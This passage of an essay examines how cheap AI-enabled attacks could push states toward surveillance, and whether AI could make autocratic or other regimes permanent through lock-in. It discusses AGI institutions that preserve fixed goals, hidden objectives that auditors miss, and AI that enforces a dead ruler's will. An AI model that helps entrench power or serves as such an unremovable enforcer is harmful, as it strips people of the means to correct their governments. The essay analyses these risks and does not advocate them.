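Governments and large companies have the most to lose from an attack and can often pay for protection. Brundage and colleagues concluded that the largest harms, such as an attack on a weapons facility, were therefore the least likely. They were more worried about small businesses, poorer countries, individuals and companies that are slow to adopt new technology.

Small organizations have had some protection because they weren't worth attacking. If a careful attack on a dentist's office costs $20,000 and would bring in $5,000, the attacker loses money. If AI reduces the cost to $500, the same attack becomes profitable. Moody's expects smaller companies to become more attractive targets for this reason, though it also considers organizations with large networks particularly exposed because they have more places to attack.

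Cheap defensive AI could help defenders. *Certifying Ghosts* cites a test in which a model small enough for a manufacturer to run on its own computers defended as well as a frontier model. But somebody has to install the AI and deal with its mistakes, and a hospital, for example, can't use an agent that might switch off the wrong machine. Bengio and colleagues point out that the lack of standard quality checks makes it difficult for defenders in critical sectors to adopt AI tools, while attackers don't face this problem.

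The most practical protection for everyone else is security built into the products they already use. Large technology companies are the most likely to provide it, as they did with spam filters. Brundage and colleagues warned that this would concentrate data and power in those companies. Nonprofit developers could provide some of it without that effect, but Stenberg's experience suggests they would need more people. Public money for maintainers would probably do more good now than another tool that sends them reports.

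Critics of an authoritarian government are in the worst position. Better policing can protect businesses from criminals, but it doesn't protect an opposition party from attacks by the government. The party can't ask the state for help, and if it relies on a large company instead, it has to hope the company won't give in to the government.

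## How attacks by small groups could lead to stronger states

Many of the people AI puts at risk of attack will expect their government to protect them. A government can do this by watching more people, restricting what they may buy or download, and stepping in before anyone commits a crime. These measures also give officials more power over people who would never attack anyone. If powerful AI is widely available, small groups might use it to do great harm, but if a few institutions control it, or watch everyone who uses it, those institutions become harder to resist. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) warns both of small groups with biological and cyber weapons and of global totalitarianism that relies on AI.

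Brundage and colleagues briefly raised the same possibility in 2018. They wrote that cyberattacks, assassinations and terrorism might undermine political institutions or give them a reason to become more authoritarian.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back once it has drawn it.

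Nuclear weapons are an example of what he means by luck. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Nobody knew this until physicists worked it out. If a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, any capable science student could eventually have destroyed a city.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three parts:

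1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

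Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few willing people cause it | Nuclear bombs that anyone can build |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to cause it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker nearly unharmed |
| 2b | A great many people have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
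| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and its users cause devastation by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Attacks by small groups with AI are Type 1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom argues that states could withstand such a vulnerability only if they were able to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. Type 2a vulnerabilities, where states themselves are the danger, call for strong global governance because domestic policing would not solve them. Some vulnerabilities would need both policing and global governance. For example, if one person could release a pathogen that killed billions, any country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

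Critics often miss that Bostrom's conclusion is conditional. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He argues that the hypothesis provides a reason to favor mass surveillance and world government, and that the strength of this reason depends roughly on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He gives no overall verdict on either, and leaves others to weigh this reason against the familiar objections.

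### How many people could, and how many would

Suppose *N* people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a probability *p* of trying in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt that year is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If a million people could carry out such an attack and one in a million would try in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year is about 63 percent. If only 10,000 people could, it is about 1 percent. Over ten years, the chance rises to almost 100 percent with a million people and about 10 percent with 10,000. Over a century, it reaches 63 percent even with 10,000. Limiting how many people have a capability can therefore delay an attempt for a long time, but it doesn't remove the danger.

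Many attempts would fail, but if one in twenty succeeded, a million capable people would create a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each year and a 39 percent chance over ten years. To hold the yearly chance to 0.1 percent, about 999 of every 1,000 attempts would have to fail. Ordinary police forces don't come close to stopping that share of murders or robberies, which helps explain why Bostrom thinks prevention would take surveillance of a kind no state has ever had.

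The formula also assumes that people able to cause a catastrophe are as willing to do so as anyone else, which may be too pessimistic. If the ability required years of training in biology, and trained biologists were ten times less likely than other people to attempt mass murder, the yearly chance that at least one of a million of them would make an attempt would fall from 63 percent to about 10 percent. But AI might weaken this protection by supplying the training to people who lack it.

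### Is the world really so vulnerable?

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay from an effective altruism forum, doubts that many people both want a global catastrophe and could cause one. Most terrorists want something else, such as territory or a change of policy, so governments can sometimes negotiate with them. Groups that want destruction for its own sake are much smaller, and probably less competent. The essay also points out that some people have long wanted to do terrible things, and that doing so already seems fairly feasible, yet the worst has not happened. Either catastrophes are harder to cause than they look, or the people who want them are less able than feared, or existing defenses work better than expected.

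This is a reasonable argument about existing technology, but it is little help in judging a technology that nobody has invented. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains, each under a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But once they understood enough chemistry, one of them might be able to set the whole surface alight, since magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, though Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations. They could not have learned of this danger from their long record of safety. Nielsen calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis" and doubts that anyone can test either hypothesis in the usual way, because both concern all the technologies that people might ever invent.

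Defenses might also keep pace with new threats. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that most dangerous inventions have antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could protect people from an engineered virus, with no need for surveillance. On this view, rapid progress on many fronts is safer than slow progress, because the antidote is more likely to arrive before the danger or soon after it.

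The argument's weak point is its assumption that inventing an antidote is enough. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that a dangerous technology may have to be used only once, in one place, while a protective one may have to work everywhere all the time. A new vaccine, for example, protects nobody until it has been made and given to people. The essay's author replied that a technology should count as an antidote only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger when both appear together. That definition answers the objection, but it leaves open how many dangers have antidotes that good.

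### When protection becomes the danger

Bostrom describes one form that preventive policing might take, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year.

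Accuracy might be a bigger obstacle than cost. One person in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. A system that caught all of them, but wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, would also flag 8 million others, or a thousand for every real attacker. Bostrom thinks that after several cities were lost, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even that would require a system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in ten thousand.

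Such a system would take years to build, while a new danger might emerge with only days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He concedes that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would carry a risk even if nobody intended to activate it.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that surveillance would do harm even with good people in charge, because people who know someone is watching become less willing to try strange ideas. Bad leaders could use it to stay in power. Someone who wanted to do great harm would also have a reason to seek a job in the surveillance agency. A government that had built the system to prevent catastrophes could easily extend it to ordinary crime, then perhaps to protest.

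*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further and claims that a global surveillance state would increase the overall risk of catastrophe. It argues that such a state must stay in power to do its job, so it will crush dissent, and that states have been responsible for many of the deadliest events in history. Some commenters replied that the essay mistakes a possibility Bostrom analyzes for a plan he recommends, and that stronger surveillance could be temporary and limited to certain activities. They are mostly right about Bostrom, but the misreading is understandable because his summary for policymakers says that a general defense against such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

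Suppose surveillance cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and that a lasting global tyranny would be just as bad as the catastrophe. Surveillance would then be worth having only if it raised the yearly chance of such a tyranny by less than about 0.9 percentage points. Nobody knows how much surveillance would change either risk, but the comparison suggests that surveillance is much easier to justify against a large, well-understood danger than as insurance against unknown ones, because the risk of abuse begins as soon as the system exists.

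Surveillance might even create more attackers. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism turns some of its victims into people who want to see civilization destroyed. The effect is named after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. The novel isn't evidence that this happens, and Ćirković doesn't measure how common such people are. But if a surveillance state stopped 90 percent of attempted attacks while making people ten times as likely to try, just as many would succeed as before.

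Ćirković would rather reduce the number of willing attackers by opposing totalitarian movements, and map possible technologies in advance so that researchers know which ones are dangerous. Bostrom had already doubted that reducing the number of willing attackers would help much. In the earlier example, halving that number would lower the chance of an attempt within one year from 63 to 39 percent, but the chance within ten years would only fall from almost 100 to 99.3 percent.

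### What governments and the public did after past attacks

No AI-assisted attack has yet killed enough people to test these arguments. The closest evidence, from terrorism, suggests that frightened people quickly accept new government powers, which governments are then slow to give up.

Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed 1,448 Americans between November 2001 and January 2002 for *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004). The more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties. People who distrusted the federal government were less willing to trade liberty for security, however threatened they felt. Black Americans were much less willing to make that trade than white Americans. A single survey can't show that the attacks of September 11 caused these attitudes, because people who worry more may always have cared less about civil liberties.

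Polls that repeat a question are better evidence of change. Just after the attacks, 55 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Ten years later only 40 percent thought so, but many of the powers Congress granted in 2001 were still in force.

President George W. Bush signed the main law, the Patriot Act, 45 days after the attacks. Congress set sixteen of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. The National Security Agency (NSA) secretly relied on one of the two that stayed temporary, which covered business records, to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the program in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and the provision lapsed in 2020.

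The program seems to have done little for security. In 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) notes that the government exaggerated how many attacks the NSA's surveillance had prevented. Citizens can't easily judge whether a secret power is worth keeping when the agency that uses it also supplies the evidence.

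France declared a state of emergency on the night of November 13, 2015, when terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. The emergency let officials order searches and house arrests without a judge's prior approval. Within weeks, they had put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest ahead of a UN summit unrelated to the attacks. Parliament extended the emergency six times. Just before it ended in November 2017, a new law moved milder versions of several of the powers into ordinary legislation. Parts of that law were temporary until parliament made them permanent in 2021. Britain made a similar change more slowly. It passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, and successive versions remained in force until a permanent law replaced them a generation later.

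These are prominent cases, and people may be more likely to remember emergency powers that lasted than ones that ended, such as the wartime identity cards Britain abolished in 1952. Surveillance was also becoming cheaper, so the cases can't show how much it would have grown without the attacks. But they make it hard to believe that emergency powers usually end with the emergency. In the American case, a deadline forced Congress to vote, but the deadline had not been enough until a leak revealed what Congress was voting on.

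Emergencies other than terrorism can have the same effect. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites the sociologist David Lyon's argument that surveillance during the Covid-19 pandemic sped up the adoption of AI monitoring. Strong institutions help, but *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the political scientist Steven Feldstein's finding that even democracies with robust oversight "frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programs".

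AI could make emergency powers last even longer by making them cheaper to maintain. A measure that requires thousands of police officers is expensive, so even a government that likes it has some reason to end it. The government would have no such financial reason to stop using software that reads messages for a few million dollars a year.

### Turning to companies for protection

People can also look to technology companies for protection. Brundage and colleagues expected the largest to become "technological safe havens" because they own the products people use and see attacks on a huge scale as they happen. The researchers also expected carmakers, medical firms and other sellers of connected products to come under pressure to offer similar protection. They thought people would deal less often with small businesses and governments.

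Larger organizations have an advantage in defending against attacks because they see more of them. Suppose a new kind of fraud reaches one account in a million each day. An email provider with a billion accounts sees a thousand examples on the first day and can start blocking the fraud that evening. A provider with 100,000 accounts sees one example every ten days. Customers who want to be safe will move to the larger provider, which then sees even more attacks and becomes safer still. This concentration can happen without anyone intending it, and each customer may be making a sensible choice.

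A company that protects people from fraud has to inspect their messages, payments and logins, so it learns a great deal about them. It also decides what counts as a threat, and could mistake a banned political group's messages for fraud or agree to treat them as fraud. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* adds that private ownership can lend legitimacy to surveillance that the state could not legally carry out itself. Governments may also come to depend on these companies, as Anthropic's control over early access to Mythos suggests.

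Nielsen is surprised that this kind of power has not done more harm. He points out that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most of the people it watched. One explanation is that Apple has no police force and makes money by keeping its customers happy. These facts protect people less if a government can demand the data. Nielsen is also uneasy that nearly every technical solution to a technological danger gives more power to the people who build technology.

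A government could reduce this dependence by requiring large companies to share information about new attacks with smaller ones. The small provider in the example could then block the fraud the same evening, and customers would have less reason to leave. The rule should cover attack methods but not the contents of people's messages, or it would become another way to spread private data.

### Ways out of the dilemma

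The most attractive proposal, known as defensive acceleration, is to spread defensive technology so widely that nobody needs to watch or exclude anyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that these defenses would have to work against every kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe, because threats of retaliation don't deter terrorists who have no territory to lose or don't mind dying. Clean indoor air and secure software are worth having anyway and give nobody power over anyone else, but they are unlikely to protect against every such weapon.

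Narrow limits on the most dangerous capabilities could reduce some of the remaining risk. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own machines. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous pathogens, and suppliers could verify their customers. In the earlier arithmetic, these measures would reduce the number of people with a dangerous capability from a million toward 10,000, while leaving nearly everyone else alone. The same reasoning supports not letting AI models help people design pathogens.

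Narrow limits fail when the ingredients are already widely available, and they weaken once someone releases a comparable open-weight model. They can also restrain the wrong people. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* gives the example of laser uranium enrichment, which is useful for both power stations and bombs. A ban would be more likely to stop General Electric than North Korea. This is a good reason to choose a few limits carefully, but not to have none, since a small group of terrorists has far fewer resources than North Korea.

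Where some surveillance is unavoidable, its designers can make it harder to abuse. Bostrom proposes "structured transparency", under which a search requires permission from several independent parties and reveals only what the investigation needs. Cryptography already makes some of this possible. If police want to know which phones were near three different crime scenes, a method described in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* can compare encrypted lists of the phones near each scene and reveal only the numbers on all three. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests using AI systems as monitors and wiping their memories afterward, so that no official sees what innocent people said.

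Nielsen would like to see "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it both protects liberty and prevents catastrophe. He finds it encouraging that most existing systems have little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements to make. It is less encouraging that the people who run those systems have had decades to make these improvements and have not done so. A technical guarantee also lasts only as long as nobody can replace the software. A government that controls the updates could change a system designed to discard what it records so that it keeps the data instead, and the public might not find out.

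The safeguards therefore need people outside the government's control who can inspect the software, read the search logs and go to court. Amodei favors legal limits on AI surveillance and thinks democracies should use AI for national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. That principle is sound, but a frightened legislature can easily persuade itself that a new power is consistent with it.

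The best time to set the rules for emergency powers is before an attack. A legislature could decide now which powers the government would get, have them expire within months unless a large majority renewed them, and require, before each vote, an independent report on what they had achieved. The opposition should be able to see the secret parts of that report. These rules would not have stopped Congress from passing the Patriot Act, but members voting to renew it would have known about the bulk collection of phone records.

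## Whether a shift in power could become permanent

Emergency powers that outlast an emergency can still end. Congress stopped the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, fourteen years after the September 11 attacks that prompted it. Some writers fear that AI could make a shift in power impossible to reverse for centuries or much longer. Past autocracies have ended for a few recurring reasons, and whether a future one could last that long depends largely on whether AI could remove those reasons.

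### What lock-in means

Lock-in occurs when a political order or set of goals becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. *What is lock-in?* compares several definitions. A broad one covers any property of the world that will very probably last for a very long time. A narrower one, from the physicist Jess Riedel, requires a singleton whose values do not change. "Singleton" is Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

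A regime can last a long time without being permanent. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled Japan for about 250 years after winning the siege of Osaka in 1615, and kept the country largely closed to foreigners. They survived partly because no strong outsider challenged them, and they fell in 1868, fifteen years after American warships arrived to demand trade.

A terrible outcome can also be short-lived. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years, and Germans now live under a different political order, though the deaths it caused cannot be reversed. Conversely, a harmless or even good arrangement could become locked in.

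Finally, an institution can survive while its aims change. The Communist Party has governed China since 1949, but after Mao Zedong's death, Deng Xiaoping began moving the country toward a market economy. Preserving a set of goals is therefore harder than only keeping an organization in power.

### How autocracies have ended

Most dictators who lose power against their will lose it to people they work with. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who left office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 and for whom it was clear how they left. Regime insiders removed 205 of them. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. The count leaves out natural deaths and constitutional changes of leader, such as hereditary successions.

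Autocratic regimes often survive the fall of their leader. Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime as the rules that determine which group supplies the leaders and who influences policy. The median regime lasted 14 years, about twice as long as the average leader. About 45 percent of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. About 13 percent of military regimes failed each year, compared with about 2 percent of monarchies.

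An autocrat's natural death is especially unlikely to end the regime. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was intact a year later in 87 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent after other kinds of exit, according to Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016). Elites who supported a ruler until the end usually have good reason to unite behind a successor.

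The usual causes of collapse also change over time. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* reports that the share of autocrats ousted by revolt rose from 4 to 12 percent after the Cold War, while coups became less common. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) examined more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, and found that coups and uprisings had come in waves since 1789. Regimes were more likely to collapse in poor countries and when growth was slow.

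### What AI would have to do

To protect a ruler from insiders, AI would have to do the work of the generals and ministers who might otherwise rebel, or watch them so closely that they couldn't conspire. Svolik explains that no independent authority can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, so the allies' only effective protection is the threat to overthrow him. A few dictators, such as Stalin, become so powerful that their allies can no longer make that threat. AI might make such dictators much more common.

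But if AI protects a dictator from insiders by letting him rule without a strong party or army, the regime could become more vulnerable to his death, because there may be nobody able to manage the succession. In Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's study, 22 percent of highly personalized dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6 percent of those with stronger institutions. In Guinea, the army seized power days after Sékou Touré died in 1984.

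AI could help with succession by extending the ruler's life, by choosing and monitoring an heir, or by carrying out the ruler's instructions after death. Prospect mentions that Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping have discussed living longer, and that Putin suggested organ transplants. But a longer life would only postpone succession, and an heir might have different ideas. Only AI that followed the dead ruler's instructions would avoid handing power to another person.

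To stop a revolt, AI would have to identify the organizers early or supply force that doesn't depend on soldiers' willingness to shoot. In Romania in 1989, the army refused to keep using force against protesters, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was under arrest within three days.

AI could prevent a state's defeat in war only by making it too strong for any foreign power to defeat or by helping it eliminate its foreign rivals. Surveilling its own citizens would do little to help. Svolik counted only 16 leaders removed by foreign intervention, but most dictators gave powerful countries little reason to invade. A ruler who seemed close to dominating the world would give them much more reason to do so.

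Economic failure has no category of its own in Svolik's count because it works through the other causes. A crisis gives people a reason to rebel and leaves the ruler less money to pay supporters. AI could make the country richer, but the ruler could still lose power through bad decisions. Dictators have sometimes done so by starting a war or calling an election that they expected to win. Better advice from AI could help prevent such mistakes, but only if the ruler took it.

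### The arithmetic of durability

If a regime has the same chance *p* of collapsing every year, it lasts 1/*p* years on average, and its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a fairly realistic yearly chance of 5 percent, half of such regimes would end within about 14 years, which matches the median that Geddes and colleagues found.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Average life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
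|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% |

AI would have to cut a regime's yearly chance of collapse fiftyfold, from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, to give it even a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. It would also have to address every cause of collapse. Suppose the 5 percent consists of 3 percentage points from insiders, 1 from revolt, 0.5 from succession and 0.5 from war. If AI eliminated the first three, the regime would still have a 0.5 percent chance of losing a war each year. It would last 200 years on average, but its chance of lasting a thousand would be less than 1 percent. Better surveillance could not raise that chance, because only the risk from war would remain.

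The causes aren't independent either. A lost war can lead to a coup, and if the same AI runs the police, the army and the economy, one fault could disable all three at once.

### Caplan on stable totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that a totalitarian government might last indefinitely. Such a government tries to turn people into willing servants of their rulers, and uses far more brutality than it needs to stay in power. In a summary on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Nazi Germany lost a war, the Soviet Union became much less murderous after Stalin died, and China changed course after Mao. If future rulers could learn to avoid such endings, the short lives of past regimes would be weak evidence that future ones will be short-lived too.

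Caplan thinks that whether a totalitarian state lasts depends mainly on succession. Such a state needs successors who still believe in the system, which is easier if they never encounter outside ideas. But a state that shuts out those ideas falls behind its freer rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate everyone without falling behind. Caplan therefore considers the main dangers to be political movement toward world government and any technology that helps solve the succession problem.

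In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan warns that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could help bring about a greater threat. This is a serious objection to the global governance that Bostrom considers as a defense against catastrophe.

Caplan's historical argument relies on very few cases, and North Korea complicates it. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice while keeping out most foreign influence, and the country has fallen far behind South Korea economically as a result. Rulers do face the dilemma Caplan describes, but some are willing to accept poverty to stay in power.

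AI could also weaken the dilemma. If AI did a country's research, the government could keep its people isolated without falling as far behind its rivals. And if AI carried out a dead ruler's instructions, the government would depend less on an heir who still believed in them.

Caplan gave a 5 percent probability that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand, though he acknowledged that this was partly guesswork. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, based on a "highly simplified calculation". The two figures may be closer than they look, since 5 percent over a thousand years is about half a percent per century. Both should be lower than the chance that a few people gain control at all, because those people would also have to keep it.

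### Goals that never drift

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, make a more ambitious argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work people can. They argue that it would make extreme lock-in technologically feasible, not that lock-in is likely. The argument has three premises:

1. Detailed specifications of goals can be kept intact far into the future.
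2. With enough investment, people could build AGI-based institutions that faithfully pursue those goals until something outside stops them.
3. Such an institution could defend itself if most of the world's economic and military powers supported it.

They conclude that the institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The first premise is quite secure, because computers can store several copies of a file and use the majority to repair any that change. Suppose the institution keeps five copies and repairs them annually, and each copy has an independent one in a thousand chance of being corrupted in a year. It loses the original only if at least three copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is about 10 × 0.001³, or one in a hundred million, each year, and about 1 percent over a million years.

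The second premise is much less certain. Developers would have to build AI that reliably pursued the intended goals, even as it learned, met new situations and built its successors. Today's methods for aligning AI are imperfect, and auditors can miss a hidden objective. An institution could regularly compare its AI systems with a stored original and replace any that had changed, which no human organization can do with its staff. But this would also preserve any mistake in the original.

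The third premise requires that no outside rival be strong enough to defeat the institution. This might happen if one country dominated AI or if the major powers reached an agreement. Even then, to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, the institution would have to keep its yearly chance of collapse to about one in ten million.

Holden Karnofsky relied on the possibility of lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history. But in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of that case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

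### Errors, second thoughts and factions

An institution can store a set of goals perfectly and still misunderstand them. For example, a ruler might order AI to protect the nation from foreign influence. Five centuries later, the borders, language and population may all have changed, and the stored text won't be enough to determine who counts as foreign. Errors can also accumulate when one generation of AI trains the next. If each generation has a 1 percent chance of subtly changing the goals, the goals have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred generations intact. Comparing every generation with the original would help only if the person or system making the comparison could recognize the change.

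A closed system also has fewer people who can point out its mistakes. The world relied for years on cryptography with weaknesses that two competing companies found only in 2026. A regime with no rivals and no free researchers might leave such a weakness in its own defenses for much longer. However, such errors wouldn't necessarily free anyone. A government could drift away from its founder's goals and remain just as oppressive, perhaps permanently.

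Rulers also change their minds, so they would have to decide whether their AI's goals could be revised. If the ruler can revise the goals, so can anyone who deceives or replaces the ruler. If each successor has a 10 percent chance of abandoning the founder's goals, those goals have about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten successors. If nobody can revise the goals, the ruler can't correct any mistakes in them. Most rulers would probably refuse to give up that control, which is a good reason to doubt that lock-in would happen early. A dying ruler who distrusted every possible heir might be more willing.

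Factions could form around the AI systems. Engineers who maintain them, or officials who interpret their instructions, would become insiders, and insiders have removed more dictators than everyone else combined. If AI did this work too, the systems that ran the army and the treasury might receive different information and reach conflicting conclusions about what their common goals required. Copies with the same goals could probably resolve such conflicts more easily than generals and ministers do, since none would be competing for personal power. But this depends on the second premise, that their goals are the same and remain so.

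Failed predictions of permanence are another reason to doubt that a shift in power could become permanent. Hitler's Reich was supposed to last a thousand years but fell after twelve. However, rulers' boasts are poor evidence because they aren't sincere forecasts. Observers have also been too quick to expect change. When Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, died in 2016 after ruling since independence, many commentators speculated about the country's future, but power passed smoothly to the prime minister. Past regimes also all depended on human supporters, so their record doesn't rule out a more durable regime that is less dependent on them.

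Even a small chance that AI could make a regime much more durable matters over long periods. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that AI has reduced a regime's yearly risk of collapse to 0.1 percent, and a 95 percent chance that the risk is still 5 percent. The regime then has about a 1.8 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, nearly all of it from the case in which AI has reduced the risk. If the regime survived its first century, the probability that AI had reduced the risk would rise from 5 percent to about 89 percent. People would then have good evidence that the regime was durable, but they might no longer be able to end it.

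It is more plausible that AI would help autocracies last much longer than that it would make them permanent, because this wouldn't require AI with perfectly stable goals or a world without rivals. If AI cut the yearly chance of collapse from 5 percent to 1 percent, autocracies would last a century on average instead of twenty years, and most people who were adults when such a regime began would die before it ended.

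### Could democracy be made permanent?

AI could help preserve a democracy as well as a dictatorship, for example by refusing to take part in a coup. Djuve and colleagues found that full democracies, like full autocracies, already break down less often than regimes that mix the two. Elections also give a democracy a regular way to replace its leaders, so it doesn't depend on one person's health or choice of heir.

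Whether a permanent democracy would count as lock-in depends partly on the definition. If voters could always remove their government, the democracy would meet the broad definition, because that ability would be locked in, but not Riedel's, because voters could still change the government's goals. The difference matters because much of the fear of lock-in is that people couldn't correct mistakes, and elections are one of the main ways they do so.

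However, the rules of a democracy can be mistaken. Djuve and colleagues count a country with competitive elections as changing regime when it extends the vote from men to everyone. By that standard, if AI had made democratic regimes permanent in 1900, women in nearly every country would still be unable to vote.

Countries have used constitutions to put some rules beyond the reach of ordinary majorities, with mixed results. The US Constitution prohibited any amendment that would let Congress ban the slave trade before 1808. Germany's Basic Law permanently protects human dignity and democratic government from amendment, but allows the German people to adopt a new constitution. People interpret and enforce both documents, so later generations can reconsider what the words mean. They would lose that ability if AI enforced one fixed interpretation.

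In the comments on Caplan's 2005 post, one reader proposes avoiding the danger he describes through a carefully planned democratic world government with constitutional limits. Another objects that governments already ignore written limits, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. The first reader answers that balanced powers would at least hamper a would-be despot, who would also have no foreign enemies to use as an excuse. The objection is stronger, because people can flee to a rival country or ask it for help, and no constitution can fully replace those options.

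It would therefore be safer to use AI to protect the means of correcting a government, such as elections, independent courts and a free press, than to enforce any particular set of policies. Even these protections should be amendable through a slow and demanding process, and no single AI system or developer should have the final say on what they mean.
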